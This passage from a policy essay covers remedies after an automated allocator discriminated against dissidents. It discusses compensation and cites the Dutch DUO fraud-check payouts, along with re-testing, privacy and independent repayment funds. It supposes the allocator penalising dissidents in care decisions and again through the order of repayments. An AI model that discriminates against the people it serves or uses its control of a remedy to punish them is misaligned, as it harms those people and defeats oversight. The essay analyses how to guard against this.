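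Arrears are hard to calculate because nobody can tell which 500 of the 1,500 refusals the penalty caused. The operator could pay each family a third of its loss, which would undercompensate the real victims, or pay every family in full, which would cost three times as much. Paying in full is better for basic provision. A month of missed care cannot be delivered afterwards, so families who missed care should get money instead.

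The Dutch government chose to compensate students broadly. Erasmus Magazine's *10,000 students to receive compensation after discriminatory fraud checks* reports that the government set aside €61 million to repay about 10,000 people. According to Cursor, the government then offered €2,000 each to the students who had been fined or had to repay grants, and €500 each to about 12,000 more who had received an inspection visit but faced no financial consequences. The minister accepted that some real fraudsters would be paid too, because the discrimination had made the evidence against them unlawful.

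Half of the €80 million set aside for this second scheme will go on running it, and the process may last until 2030. Students can ask for an individual assessment if they think the standard payment is too low, but that takes longer. A quick standard payment with the right to claim more later would be the safer default for people who depend on the money for food.

### Re-testing and publishing

After the operator corrects the cause, the auditor has to test the repaired system with new cases, since a repair may fix only the examples in her report. The new test needs at least as much statistical power as the first, and should cover other services in case the penalty has moved to them. She should also track how the system treats the people who complained. The Danish act lets workers claim compensation if an employer punishes them for demanding equal treatment, and recipients would need the same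 protection.

She can publish the method, the size of the gap, the uncertainty and the operator's reply without naming anyone. Individual stories need more care than totals, because a reader might recognise a family from details such as a teenage son and a grandmother with dementia.

Payments can also expose people. A landlord or an employer who saw a bank transfer marked "political discrimination compensation" would learn that the recipient is a dissident. The operator should use the same neutral label as for every other correction and explain the reason in a private letter. In the Dutch case, Erasmus Magazine's *Repayment of unjust DUO fines could take years* (2025) reports that the letter to students mentioned an unjust decision but not the discrimination. Leaving the discrimination out of the letter keeps victims from learning what happened to them.

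### When the allocator has to carry out the remedy

If the allocator also handles the repayments, it can penalise dissidents a second time by paying them last. DUO ran its own repayments, and in April 2025 a spokesperson said it was still working out what order to pay people in. Nothing suggests that DUO used the order to punish anyone, but an allocator under suspicion should not be free to choose it.

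It would also be dangerous to give the allocator a list of the dissidents it owes. A safer method is to rerun everyone's past decisions on the corrected model and compensate anyone who would have received more, whatever their politics. An outside auditor can check a sample of the results. The rerun requires an intact log and a model whose repair has passed the new test. It also misses people who never applied, who would need a way to claim through a court or a union.

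The government can place the money in a fund that the allocator doesn't control before the review begins. If the allocator misses a published deadline, the fund pays automatically and a court recovers the cost from the operator. The auditor should also compare how long dissidents and others wait for repayment.

Care, housing and electricity are harder to replace than money. A court can enforce an order for the Saturday carer only if some carers remain outside the allocator's control, and the same is true of homes and generators. The people running these services must be able to act on a court order without the allocator's approval.
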